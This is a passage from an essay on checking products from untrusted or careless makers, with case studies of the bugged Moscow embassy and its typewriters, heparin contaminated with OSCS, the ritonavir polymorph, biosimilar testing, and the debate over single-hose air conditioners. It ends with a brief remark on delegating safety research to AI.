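Other inspectors had searched for radio signals, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect the devices' very short transmissions. The Soviets could also switch the devices off remotely during an inspection. Maneki notes that even with a newer instrument, inspectors would have needed some luck, because the typewriter and the device both had to be on while the instrument was tuned to the right frequencies. A dormant hardware Trojan similarly escapes ordinary chip tests because it is inactive during them. An X-ray shows an extra part whether or not it is working.

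Moving the equipment to Maryland let the searchers dismantle machines and take thousands of X-rays without the Soviets noticing or interfering. The searchers were also safer there, since Soviet agents had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs.

The searchers also had good reference objects, because IBM had made many typewriters of the same models. The Soviets had probably added the devices while their customs officials held the shipments, so a machine that had never been to the Soviet Union was very likely to be clean. This made it much easier to authenticate than a reference warhead. By comparing an embassy typewriter with a clean one, a searcher could spot an extra part without knowing what a listening device looked like. Written specifications would have been less useful, because NSA staff often found that diagrams of embassy equipment did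 not match what the supplier had delivered.

The NSA also prepared for future searches. Before sending the replacement equipment to Moscow, staff X-rayed and dismantled every item and recorded anything unusual, so that they could compare each item with its records when it came back.

Even with these advantages, the technician who found the first device thought he had been lucky to find it. He had looked at so many X-rays over so many hours that he could easily have missed it. The team had used more than 10,000 sheets of film, over three times what the manufacturer produced in a year. One analyst had been discouraging wide use of X-rays because film was so hard to get.

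Suppose a tired searcher has an even chance of spotting the device in any one bugged typewriter. If a batch contains six bugged machines, the searcher has only a 1 in 64 chance of missing them all, but also only a 1 in 64 chance of finding them all on the first pass. Such a search is likely to reveal that an attack is under way, but it is unreliable for showing that a particular batch is clean. Replacing the equipment protected the embassy even from devices that the searchers missed.

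### A building made by the other side

The United States was also putting up a new embassy. According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, a 1972 agreement let the Soviet side build the foundation and frame with its own materials. Construction of the chancery, an eight-storey office building, began in 1979.

American officials expected the Soviets to plant listening devices in the embassy building. Hyde (1990), in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, quotes James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who investigated the project, as testifying that the plan had assumed the United States could detect and neutralise whatever the Soviets put in. American officials had accepted a building built by an adversary because they were confident they could check it.

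The Soviets were building their own embassy in Washington at the time and supervised the work much more closely, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). In Washington, about 30 Soviet staff watched an average of 100 American workers, or one watcher for every three or four workers. The Soviets used only concrete poured on site and inspected all materials before use. In Moscow, 20 to 30 members of the US Navy's construction force watched 600 to 800 Soviet workers, or one watcher for every 20 to 40 workers, and the concrete components were made off site without American supervision.

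A KGB defector warned in 1980 that the Soviets planned to fill the building with listening devices, and American investigators first confirmed this in 1982. Construction continued until August 1985, when the United States locked the Soviet workers out. By then the building was about 65% complete, according to GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from the congressional audit office. The US government had spent about $23 million of the $65 million budgeted for it.

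The serious search began only then. Technical teams worked around the clock in an unfinished and often unheated building. They kept silent in case some of the devices were active, and often worked in the dark because the power had failed. The Senate committee praised their ingenuity and concluded that they had uncovered a "truly massive" surveillance system, which it thought would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to counter fully.

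The methods that had worked on typewriters did not work well on the building, because searchers had no clean copy to compare it with. They could compare one column with another, but the same producer had made them all, so an addition present in every column would look normal. The drawings showed where each column should stand but gave no complete record of what should be inside it.

The concrete was also harder to examine than a typewriter. A searcher could lay a typewriter on a sheet of film and compare its X-ray with another typewriter's. Reinforced concrete is thick and full of steel, and even two beams without bugs differ inside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that workers had also left harmless junk in the concrete to hinder scanning, so an unexpected piece of metal was often a false alarm.

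The teams could not ship the building to Maryland, either. They could remove pieces for study, but some of those pieces held the building up. Hyde (1990) explained in *Embassy Moscow* that further investigation had become prohibitively slow and expensive, partly because engineers feared that earlier removals had weakened the structure. Gertz (1987) reported in *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* that officials said in May 1987 it would take at least three years to learn the extent of the system, and that they were unsure whether they could neutralise it even then.

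Schlesinger's investigation found that the Americans did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it. The searchers therefore didn't know how small a useful device could be, and had no basis for choosing how finely to search. Finding some devices was also little reassurance, because Hyde thought the Soviets might have let them discover a few to create a false sense of security.

### Why the United States rebuilt

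The State Department estimated the costs of four main options in 1990, and none of them was to finish the search and declare the existing structure clean. *The Art of High-Tech Snooping* (Church, 1987) reported that one expert thought finding every device might require tearing the building apart. The United States would then have paid for both a search and a demolition and still had no embassy.

Demolition, on the other hand, included much of a search. Hyde put the cost of taking down all or part of the building at $10 million. Workers couldn't use explosives because American diplomats lived nearby, so they would have to dismantle it piece by piece, which would give investigators a good opportunity to look for more devices. Most of the expense came from putting up something trustworthy afterwards. Hyde gave these estimates for the main proposals under discussion in 1990:

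| Proposal | Estimated cost | Soviet-built parts that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Five floors and everything below them |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Three floors and everything below them |
| Demolish the building and start again | $270 million | Foundation and basement |
| Finish the building for ordinary use and add a secure annex | $320–350 million | The whole building, but with no secrets in it |

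Security accounted for most of the $270 million, according to GAO. The total was about four times the original $65 million budget for the chancery, though it also covered demolition and several years of inflation.

There is no comparable price for proving the building clean, because nobody knew how to do it. Senator William Cohen, in The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel*, said experts needed two to five years just to determine whether they could neutralise the devices. He preferred a new building constructed under stricter controls. The Senate committee agreed, arguing that "a significant level of doubt will always exist" about the existing one. Talking points for a presidential briefing, in CIA's *NSPG Meeting Re* (1987), recommended rebuilding significant portions and called complete replacement ideal if time and money were no constraint.

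The eventual solution was a compromise that replaced only the top of the building. Congress provided $240 million, and in 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans do the work with their own design and materials. From January 1997, contractors with top-secret clearance took the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed guards escorted the construction materials into Russia. The embassy opened in May 2000, and the total cost was more than $370 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

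Supervision has a major advantage over searching when nobody knows what a hidden device would look like. A searcher has to recognise the device, or at least notice something odd in the spot where it is hidden. A guard who keeps unauthorised people away from the materials and the site blocks devices of every design, including ones no American had thought of. Supervisors can also see inside each part before it is covered.

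Supervision depends on the guards being trustworthy. In December 1986 a Marine guard at the old embassy confessed to helping the KGB obtain classified material. Hyde, who wanted to rebuild, conceded that nobody could swear a new building contained no bugs, but he expected supervision to make bugging it much riskier and more expensive for the Soviets.

The United States never proved that the lower floors were free of listening devices. It kept them for public functions and less sensitive work, and moved classified work to the upper floors.

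### What would have counted as proof

After the Marine's confession, technicians spent weeks searching the old embassy for devices the KGB might have planted. Church reports that they found no microphones, transmitters or wires, but that American experts remained virtually certain the bugs were there.

A search that often misses devices should not change anyone's mind very much when it finds nothing. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a building contains a device, and a search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the expert should still be about 90% sure. To bring that figure below 5%, the search would need at least a 99.7% chance of finding a device if there is one.

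Nobody could measure that chance for the embassy. Colleagues could have planted test devices and counted how many the searchers found, much as the red team altered chip designs for the blue team. But this would have measured the detection rate only for devices the colleagues could think of and build.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, plans showing how his agency had bugged the new building, along with some of the equipment. Strauss replied that if he tried to use the building, people would believe Bakatin had held back a quarter of the bugs. Even if the plans were complete, the Americans could use them only to check for the listed devices, not to rule out others.

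The Americans could have checked the plans against the devices they had already found, but incomplete plans would still have passed this test. Suppose the Americans had found 20 devices, and all 20 were in the plans. If the KGB had left out a quarter of its devices at random, the chance of this would be only about 0.3%. But the KGB would have left out the best-hidden devices, which the Americans were least likely to have found.

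That left two ways to be confident about the structure. The Americans could break it into pieces so small that no working device could survive, or they could have reliable records of how it was made. They had given up the chance to collect those records when they let the Soviets cast the concrete unsupervised, but they did have such records for the new floors. The State Department approved the building for use in May 2000 based on certificates that it was substantially complete, its systems worked, and the project had complied with the law on construction security.

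## Medicines that passed every required test

Unlike the technicians who searched the Moscow embassy for listening devices, the people testing the blood thinner heparin in 2007 had no reason to suspect a problem. Some batches met the official US standard even though they contained a cheaper substance that caused severe reactions in patients. In 1998, the maker of the HIV drug ritonavir could no longer make its product reliably because a previously unknown crystal form of the drug had appeared.

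In both cases, the difficulty was knowing what to measure. Resolution and the odds of sampling the right spot mattered little. A milligram of heparin contains about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so a small sample of a well-mixed batch has practically the same composition as the rest.

### The clotting test

Doctors use heparin to stop blood from clotting, for example during heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it mostly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths, with sulfate groups attached in varying patterns. Chemists still can't read the full sequence of a chain, so for decades regulators judged heparin mainly by its effect on clotting.

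Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, trace the US standard for heparin back to 1950. It appeared in a pharmacopoeia, an official book of tests that medicines must pass. The most important test compared heparin's effect on clotting with that of a known sample. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019) explain in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* that the test relied on the assumption that a contaminated batch would be weaker than a pure one and therefore fail.

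The assumption holds for an inert filler, since a batch that is one-fifth starch is about a fifth too weak. But the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), also prevents clotting. It is a chemically modified form of chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance from animal cartilage that people take for arthritis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2008) said in a briefing that OSCS made up roughly 2% to 50% of the active ingredient in some samples.

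Both the supplier of the active ingredient and the manufacturer of the finished drug had to run the pharmacopoeia tests. In testimony to Congress, Nelson (2008) noted that the tests did not detect the contaminant at either stage. Repeating a test protects against careless work, but it doesn't help when the test itself can't detect the contaminant.

Heparin cost almost 100 times as much to make as OSCS, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. FDA investigators believed that producers of crude heparin in China had added OSCS to save money. Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened there, and the FDA never established where it began.

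### From patients' reactions to a chemical name

The FDA received its first report of severe reactions in dialysis patients on 4 January 2008, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010). Investigators initially suspected a medical device. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All of the affected centres had heparin made by Baxter, but only one of the others did, according to NEJM Clinician. The comparison pointed to Baxter's heparin without any chemical analysis, and Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January.

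Finding out what was wrong with the heparin took longer. By late February, FDA scientists could distinguish suspect lots from good ones without knowing what the difference was. But these early tests were imprecise and probably flagged some good lots too. Baxter supplied about half of the heparin in the United States, so recalling every suspect lot could have left patients without a drug they needed. The FDA delayed a wider recall until the other main manufacturer could increase production.

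Two techniques helped identify the contaminant. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a chemist puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures which radio frequencies its hydrogen atoms absorb. The frequencies depend slightly on the neighbouring atoms, so each chemical structure produces its own pattern of peaks. Heparin containing OSCS has an extra peak at about 2.15 on the standard scale, close to one of heparin's peaks but separate from it. In capillary electrophoresis, an electric field pulls molecules through a thin tube. OSCS has more sulfate groups than heparin, and therefore more charge, so the two move at different speeds and separate.

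An extra peak shows that another substance is present but does not necessarily identify it. Researchers used more elaborate forms of NMR to work out the contaminant's structure, then confirmed it by comparing the contaminant with OSCS made in a laboratory. The FDA identified the contaminant on 17 March, 73 days after the first report. Animal experiments reproduced the patients' reactions, which helped show that OSCS was the cause.

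The investigation involved more than 40 FDA centres, offices and divisions. The agency also needed outside scientists because it lacked some of the necessary instruments and expertise. One drug company assigned about 30 people to the work for a few weeks to three months.

All of this started because patients became ill, but illness was not a reliable sign of contamination. Companies later tested samples they had kept and found that OSCS had entered the global supply as early as May 2006, about 20 months before the first report. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* notes that the vast majority of patients who received contaminated lots did not report a reaction. By March 2008, at least ten countries had found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany had seen reactions increase. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*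 describes a Brazilian hospital where NMR revealed OSCS in heparin that had caused no reactions.

### How many people it harmed

The CDC's study found 152 reactions in 113 patients, none of whom died. The number of deaths elsewhere is uncertain. The FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 149 deaths between January 2007 and May 2008 among patients who had received heparin and had allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, compared with three in all of 2006.

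This is a large increase, but many of the patients were already very ill, and publicity probably led doctors to report deaths they otherwise wouldn't have. The FDA examined 94 death reports individually and judged heparin the probable or likely cause of three. It didn't know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. Devlin and colleagues put the toll at more than 100 deaths in North America. That is plausible given the size of the increase, but nobody has confirmed it case by case.

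### A crystal that appeared two years late

Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir capsules in 1996, when chemists knew of only one crystal form of the drug, now called Form I. The same molecules can often pack into several crystal forms, called polymorphs, which can dissolve at very different rates.

In 1998, a second form of the drug, Form II, started to crystallise inside the capsules. Nobody had cheated, and the molecule was still the one on the label. *Polymorph Impact on the Bioavailability and Stability of Poorly Soluble Drugs* gives Form II's solubility as about 50% lower than the first form's. Patients absorb less of a drug that dissolves poorly, so they could no longer rely on the capsules to deliver the right dose.

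Abbott could not simply return to the old form. Form II is more stable, and a tiny crystal of it can act as a seed for more. According to *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited*, once Form II had entered a laboratory, nobody there could make Form I. Some people speculated that a visitor who had been near Form II could bring it in. Abbott had to withdraw the capsules temporarily and develop a new formulation, which left patients without treatment.

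The NMR test that detected OSCS would not have helped, because chemists dissolve the sample first and the two forms are identical once dissolved. X-ray diffraction, which shows how molecules are arranged in a crystal, easily distinguishes the two forms. But it could not have found Form II in a capsule where none had formed yet. To discover the problem in 1996, Abbott would have had to find the conditions that produce Form II, rather than examine its capsules more closely.

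Form II is easy to produce now that chemists know what to look for. In *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024) made it by grinding ritonavir in a ball mill under carefully chosen conditions, and recovered the lost Form I the same way. Other researchers have found more forms. *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity* lists three polymorphs, two crystals that incorporate solvent, a more complex crystal containing other ingredients, and a glassy form.

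Drug companies now screen much more thoroughly for unknown crystal forms, and many use computers to predict which ones a molecule could adopt. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* notes that people often cite ritonavir as the reason to make these predictions for every important small-molecule drug, even when laboratory screening has found nothing worrying.

### Why one routine test worked and the other did not

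Abbott discovered its problem because capsules failed a routine test of how quickly the drug dissolves. The test detected Form II before anyone knew it existed. Heparin's clotting test also measured something the drug was supposed to do, but it missed OSCS.

A test of a product's intended function can detect anything that impairs that function, including causes nobody has thought of. Such a test could detect Form II because it made the capsules dissolve badly. But OSCS preserved the effect on clotting and added a harmful one, so timing the clots more precisely would not have exposed it. To rule out added harm, a tester has to measure something other than the benefit. An adversarial producer has a strong reason to leave the measured benefit intact.

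In both cases, checking for the fault was easy once people knew about it. A factory laboratory can run the heparin tests, and a diffraction pattern can identify Form II. Most of the difficulty was in discovering what to check, and patients suffered in the process.

### Testing for a known fault or for any difference

About three months after the crisis began, new US rules required manufacturers to test heparin with both NMR and capillary electrophoresis. In October 2009, electrophoresis was replaced by a form of chromatography that separates molecules by how strongly they stick to a charged material. The clotting test was replaced by one that measures heparin's action on two specific clotting proteins without interference from OSCS.

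Some of these are targeted tests, which check for listed faults. An untargeted test compares the whole sample with a reference to find any difference. The NMR test does some of both. Interpreting a complete heparin spectrum takes a specialist, so Szajek and colleagues describe a simplified version for factory technicians. The technicians check five groups of peaks that heparin should have. They also check several regions where it should have none, because a peak there is a warning even if nobody recognises it.

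A more thorough untargeted method compares each new sample with a library of accepted heparins. If a spectrum records the signal at 1,000 frequencies, each sample is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the few directions in which the accepted samples vary most, which lets an analyst mark out the region where they fall. A new sample outside that region is unusual, whatever the reason.

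The table compares the smallest amount of OSCS each method can detect, using figures from Szajek and colleagues, Devlin and colleagues, and the FDA briefing.

| Method | Approach | Smallest share of OSCS detected |
|---|---|---|
| Old clotting test | Measures the desired effect | Missed samples with roughly 2–50% |
| NMR, looking for the OSCS peak | Targeted | 0.25% |
| Chromatography in the current standard | Mainly targeted | 0.1% |
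| Best fluorescence tests designed for OSCS | Targeted | 0.0001% |
| NMR compared with a library | Untargeted | 3% |

The library method is 30 times less sensitive than the chromatography because it has to allow for natural variation. Heparin differs between individual pigs, and a good batch can have an unusual spectrum because of the metal ions bound to it. If the analyst sets the boundary loosely enough to pass all the good batches, small amounts of a contaminant can pass too.

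Untargeted tests miss differences that the instrument doesn't register, such as which crystal form a drug had before it was dissolved. They also miss substances whose signals are hidden by heparin's. A more detailed measurement can reduce this overlap. Two-dimensional NMR combined with a library has detected as little as 1% cow or sheep heparin in pig heparin. But the people who wrote the standard considered two-dimensional NMR too complex, slow and expensive, so the standard doesn't use it.

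Experts disagree about how well the current tests would detect a different contaminant. Szajek and colleagues, several of whom worked for the FDA or the pharmacopoeia, do not think another one could pass them. Devlin and colleagues think the methods focus heavily on OSCS and may protect poorly against other substances. The second view seems safer because, although the new standard is much broader than the old one, experience with OSCS can't show how well the standard would detect a contaminant nobody has tried.

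### Copies of biological medicines

Regulators are becoming more willing to let laboratory comparisons replace clinical trials for biosimilars. Biosimilars are copies of biological medicines, which come from living cells and vary slightly from batch to batch. In the past, makers usually had to run an efficacy trial to show that the copy worked as well as the original.

Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025) reports the FDA's estimate that comparative clinical trials of biosimilars add one to three years and cost $24 million on average, and that they often reveal little. The agency's draft guidance of October 2025 would drop them in many cases. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars* quotes three conditions for doing so. Both products must be highly purified, come from clonal cell lines and be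 well characterised. Scientists must generally understand how the measured properties affect patients. Comparing how people's bodies absorb and clear the two drugs must also be feasible and useful.

European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026), adopted in March, takes a similar position. It expects most biosimilars to need no efficacy trial, and sets out how the laboratory comparison should work:

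1. Before the comparison, the company lists the properties that could affect patients, ranks their importance and writes down how it will judge similarity.
2. It measures at least 10 batches of the original, and ideally 15 to 30 in many cases, to learn how much they vary.
3. For each important numerical property, it usually sets an acceptable range of mean ± x standard deviations, with a smaller x for more important properties.
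4. It measures its own product, usually in six or more batches, and checks whether they fall within the ranges.

If the original's potency averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 3, and x is 2, every batch of the copy should fall between 94 and 106. The company normally has to include every batch it has made at commercial scale, so it can't submit only the best ones. One weakness of the method is that a more variable original produces a wider range, which is easier to match.

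Such laboratory measurements can be much more sensitive than a trial, because patients vary far more than the measurements do. If the original helps 60% of patients and the copy helps 57%, a trial needs about 4,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If none of 600 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 0.5% by the 3/n rule.

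Companies still have to test the copy in people, partly because laboratory results can be misleading. The European agency has seen several biosimilars fail to reach the same levels in the body as the original because the two products contained different amounts of protein. The companies discovered the difference only later. The agency tells companies to measure the protein in the original rather than rely on its label. It also prefers that they remove unfamiliar impurities where possible, because laboratory tests are poor at predicting immune reactions in patients.

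The FDA has since proposed relaxing the human studies too. GaBI Online's *FDA updates draft biosimilar guidance, signalling greater flexibility for developers* explains that a company could compare its copy with a version of the original sold outside the United States, and in some cases link that version to the American one with laboratory evidence alone.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*, reports that biosimilar companies support the change but the trade group for makers of original drugs disagrees with it. Both sides have money at stake. The law firm Hogan Lovells cautions in *FDA's fast-evolving biosimilar and interchangeability frameworks* that relying almost entirely on physical and chemical comparison may raise scientific issues for complex products.

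The case for dropping the trials is strongest when scientists know which properties matter and can measure them. It also depends on the original medicine, whose trials and years of use provide the evidence that a medicine with those properties is safe and effective. A new medicine has no original to be compared with. Even for copies, the European agency would keep efficacy trials where scientists don't understand how a product works or can't measure it well enough, and it puts many cell-based medicines in this category.

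## A portable air conditioner whose weakness buyers do not notice

Heparin's testers measured the drug's benefit and missed the contaminant. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth suggests that shoppers make a similar mistake with most of what they buy. He expects that if he picked a random item in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He thinks he missed such faults when shopping because he didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI systems to miss problems for the same reason.

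A commenter reported the opposite experience. When they learn more about a popular product, they mostly discover good features, based on ideas they would never have had time to invent. They agreed that anyone could improve almost any object with enough research, but said a shopper has little time and only needs to choose something useful.

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued in detail about one product. In 2022 Wentworth complained that the top-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon had a serious fault, which a second hose would fix cheaply. Christiano agreed that the fault was real but thought it was much smaller than Wentworth claimed.

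### One hose or two

An air conditioner moves heat from indoor air to outdoor air. A portable one stands inside the room, so ideally it has two hoses. One brings in outdoor air to collect the heat, and the other carries that air back out, so the unit doesn't blow the room's own air outside.

A single-hose unit uses indoor air to carry away the heat instead. It draws air from the room, splits it into two streans and moves heat from one to the other, then blows the cool stream into the room and the hot stream out of the window. This lowers the pressure in the room slightly, so warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace the exhausted air, which engineers call infiltration.

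The leak is large. In tests described in the US Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2014), four single-hose units each blew out between 254 and 286 cubic feet of air a minute. That is enough to replace all the air in a 250-square-foot room with an eight-foot ceiling every seven or eight minutes.

A single-hose unit would easily pass the test Yudkowsky imagined for people in the Middle Ages, which was just to feel the cool air. But warm air comes in somewhere else, perhaps under a door, and a buyer who notices it has no obvious reason to blame the machine.

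Christiano estimated the loss with a simple formula. Each unit of air that leaves carries out heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. Each unit that leaks in brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. So the fraction of the cooling lost is

(T_outside − T_inside) / (T_exhaust − T_inside).

If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the machine loses 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling. A cooler exhaust increases the loss because the machine must expel more air to remove the same heat.

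### The 2022 test

Wentworth published his plan, his prediction and Christiano's in *Preregistration* (2022) before running the test. He would attach a cardboard "second hose" to a single-hose unit he already owned, then run it in a bedroom on a hot day with and without the cardboard. The main measure was how far the average indoor temperature settled below the outdoor temperature. Wentworth was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected a single-hose unit to be 25–30% less efficient than a two-hose unit, which means the second hose would increase the difference by 33–43%.

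Both were wrong. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports results from a day when it was mostly 85–88°F outside. On the low fan setting, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10%. On the high setting, the figures were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a gain of 19%.

The explanation came from a control test with the air conditioner off, in which the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. Wentworth thought cooler neighbouring rooms were probably keeping the temperature down, and that the room's temperature might also have been changing too slowly to settle during any of the tests. Either way, much of the difference he had measured did not come from the air conditioner. Suppose a room is already 13 degrees cooler than outdoors, and an air conditioner cools it by another 5 degrees with one hose and 10 with two. The second hose doubles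 the cooling, but the difference between indoors and outdoors rises only from 18 to 23 degrees, or 28%.

Wentworth therefore compared the indoor temperatures with the control, in which the machine was off and the room ended at 68.9°F. On the high setting, the room ended at 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two. By this measure, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F, as he had expected.

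A commenter asked why the figures weren't 5.6°F and 9.1°F, the results of subtracting 13.1 from 18.7 and 22.2. Wentworth answered that his calculation ignored the outdoor temperature, which had changed during the day. The commenter replied that this was a problem because the control was run in the evening, when it was only 82°F outside. A cooler evening lowers the room's temperature with the machine off, which shrinks both cooling figures and exaggerates the ratio between them. Wentworth accepted the criticism.

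| How to calculate the benefit of the second hose | Low fan | High fan |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor minus indoor temperature, as planned | 10% | 19% |
| The same, after subtracting the control | 28% | 63% |
| Indoor temperature compared with the control | Not given | 96% |

Another commenter fitted a simple model of how quickly the room gains heat and also found that the second hose nearly doubled the cooling power. But this estimate depended on the room warming by a third of a degree during one test and cooling by about half a degree during another. If the room's temperature had stayed steady in both tests, the same model would have shown an increase of only 20%.

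The difference between one hose and two in Wentworth's reanalysis was only 2.5°F, which is hard to trust. A commenter with experience of such experiments said that each test should have lasted more than a day, because a building takes about that long to respond to a change in temperature. The commenter's own measurements had been uncertain by about 1°C (1.8°F), even with fairly expensive equipment.

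Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the results. He still believed it, partly because Christiano's formula supported the same conclusion. The exhaust with one hose was 98–100°F, far below the 130°F Christiano had guessed. With the measured temperatures, the formula predicted a gain of 75–180%.

Christiano found a second mistake, which happened to cancel the first. Air leaks in and out of any building, so some of the air that a hose blows out would have left anyway, and the extra leakage is smaller than the flow through the hose. Accounting for this roughly halved his estimate of the loss. He then realised he had also neglected the energy needed to condense moisture from the incoming air, and raised the estimate to 35–40%, equivalent to a gain of 54–67% from a second hose. He said that the experiment itself had not meaningfully changed his mind.

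Wentworth concluded from the mistakes that a measure chosen in advance will usually fail to capture what its designer intended, especially on the first attempt. Christiano had missed the point about leakage but saw that it was right once someone explained it, and he connected this with his view that checking is easier than producing.

### Whether the missing hose is a fault

An engineer who had developed other consumer products objected that the air conditioner had done its job. It was hot outside, and with one hose the machine brought the room down to about 66°F, cooler than most people want. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the room was 68.9°F at the end of the control test, already comfortable by the engineer's own standard.

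More broadly, the engineer argued that designers have to consider price, the size of the box, how many boxes fit in a truck and which parts they can buy ready-made. Adding a cheap hose to a single-hose design might also produce a poor two-hose machine, which would cost more than its single-hose rivals and get worse reviews than purpose-built two-hose models.

One buyer knowingly chose a single-hose unit because it was cheaper and had only one hose to reconnect each time it was moved to another room. The buyer also said that a second hose would need its own internal ducting and probably another fan, which would add noise, and that both hoses would have to fit into a small window opening. De' Longhi, an Italian manufacturer, gave the US government similar reasons for keeping single-hose units on the market.

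Wentworth replied that a hose costs about $20 in a shop, while the air conditioner costs $300–500. He thought the hose would be worth buying unless it improved performance by well under 30%. He thought leaving it out was the profitable choice if customers didn't notice the difference, so he was not accusing manufacturers of incompetence.

The scarcity of two-hose models is consistent with both views. One commenter found that only 3 of 694 models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses, and took this as evidence that the market gives people what they need, because the Dutch use air conditioning on only a few days a year. Wentworth's theory also predicts few two-hose models, since buyers who don't know about the leak won't pay to prevent it. The engineer blamed cost and packaging for the lack of hose insulation, while Wentworth thought manufacturers leave it out because buyers wouldn't notice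 the benefit.

Evidence of what buyers choose once they understand the problem would be more informative, but the discussion contains only conflicting anecdotes. The buyer who knew about the leak still chose a one-hose model. Another person bought an efficient window unit because it was quiet, then found that it saved more than $15 a month, and said they would have given efficiency more weight if they had known.

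### What the official rating measures

Shoppers who can't test an air conditioner can look at its efficiency rating. For years, the standard industry test compared the air entering the machine with the cooled air coming out, and ignored the air leaking into the room. The Department of Energy pointed out that this could make a single-hose unit look better than a two-hose one with similar parts, because the single-hose unit uses cool indoor air to carry away its heat.

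In 2014 the department tried a more complete test. It put each machine in a chamber kept at 80°F, connected the hoses to a second chamber at 95°F, and let air from the hot chamber replace the air the machine blew out. It then measured the net heat the machine removed from the cooler chamber. Two of the four single-hose units added more heat than they removed. On average, the single-hose units had 92% less cooling capacity than advertised, and the two-hose units had 69% less.

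The department repeated the test on four machines with milder air leaking in. The table shows the net cooling in British thermal units per hour (Btu/h), the usual American measure. (10,000 Btu/h is about 2.9 kilowatts.)

| Machine and advertised capacity | Leaked air at 95°F | At 87°F | At 82°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hose, 9,500 | −641 | 4,048 | 7,040 |
| Two hoses, 9,500 | 3,380 | 6,269 | 7,801 |
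| One hose, 13,000 | 1,841 | 7,808 | 10,469 |
| Two hoses, 13,000 | 3,442 | 6,396 | 8,147 |

At 95°F, the two-hose machine cooled more in both pairs. At 87°F and 82°F, the larger single-hose machine cooled more than its two-hose counterpart. These are different products, so the number of hoses doesn't explain every difference, but the disadvantage of having one hose depends on the weather. Your Best Digs' *The Best Portable Air Conditioners* similarly reports that a second hose has little benefit at 80–90°F, but that above 95°F a single-hose unit will heat the room.

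How badly a single-hose unit performs in a test depends largely on the test temperature. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2016) set a method that accounts for outdoor air that leaks into the room. It tests units at outdoor temperatures of 95°F and 83°F, with the room at 80°F. According to *Preregistration*, the 83°F test gets 80% of the weight, even though the leaked air is then only three degrees warmer than the room.

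If the exhaust is 33 degrees hotter than the room, as it was in Wentworth's one-hose tests, then by Christiano's formula, which ignores humidity, the machine loses 9% of its cooling when it is 83°F outside and 45% when it is 95°F. The weighted average loss is 16%. A shopper who sees only the combined rating could easily miss the much larger loss on the hottest days.

The department chose the milder temperature because it represents average conditions during the 750 hottest hours of the year, when it expects people to use these machines. Efficiency groups and Californian utilities wanted a single test at 95°F, when buyers most need cooling. De' Longhi had warned that an earlier proposal to count leaked air could drive single-hose units off the market. The department replied that the milder conditions it had since adopted would reduce this concern.

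The official method also calculates the effect of leaked air for single-hose units instead of measuring it. When the Department of Energy compared a similar calculation with its two-chamber test in 2014, the calculated figure was too high for five of the six machines. For the four that cooled the chamber, the excess was between 16% and 116%.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) introduced a new efficiency measure, but manufacturers don't have to use it until the government sets standards based on it. Efficiency groups complained that portable units could still appear more efficient than window units, though they are generally less efficient. The department replied that people use the two differently. In a survey that utilities submitted, 22% of portable-unit owners used theirs as their main source of cooling, compared with 47% of window-unit owners.

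Independent tests can also be flawed. Christiano had cited a test in which the review site Wirecutter ran the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference. But the testers had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, where its cold air would have the most effect.

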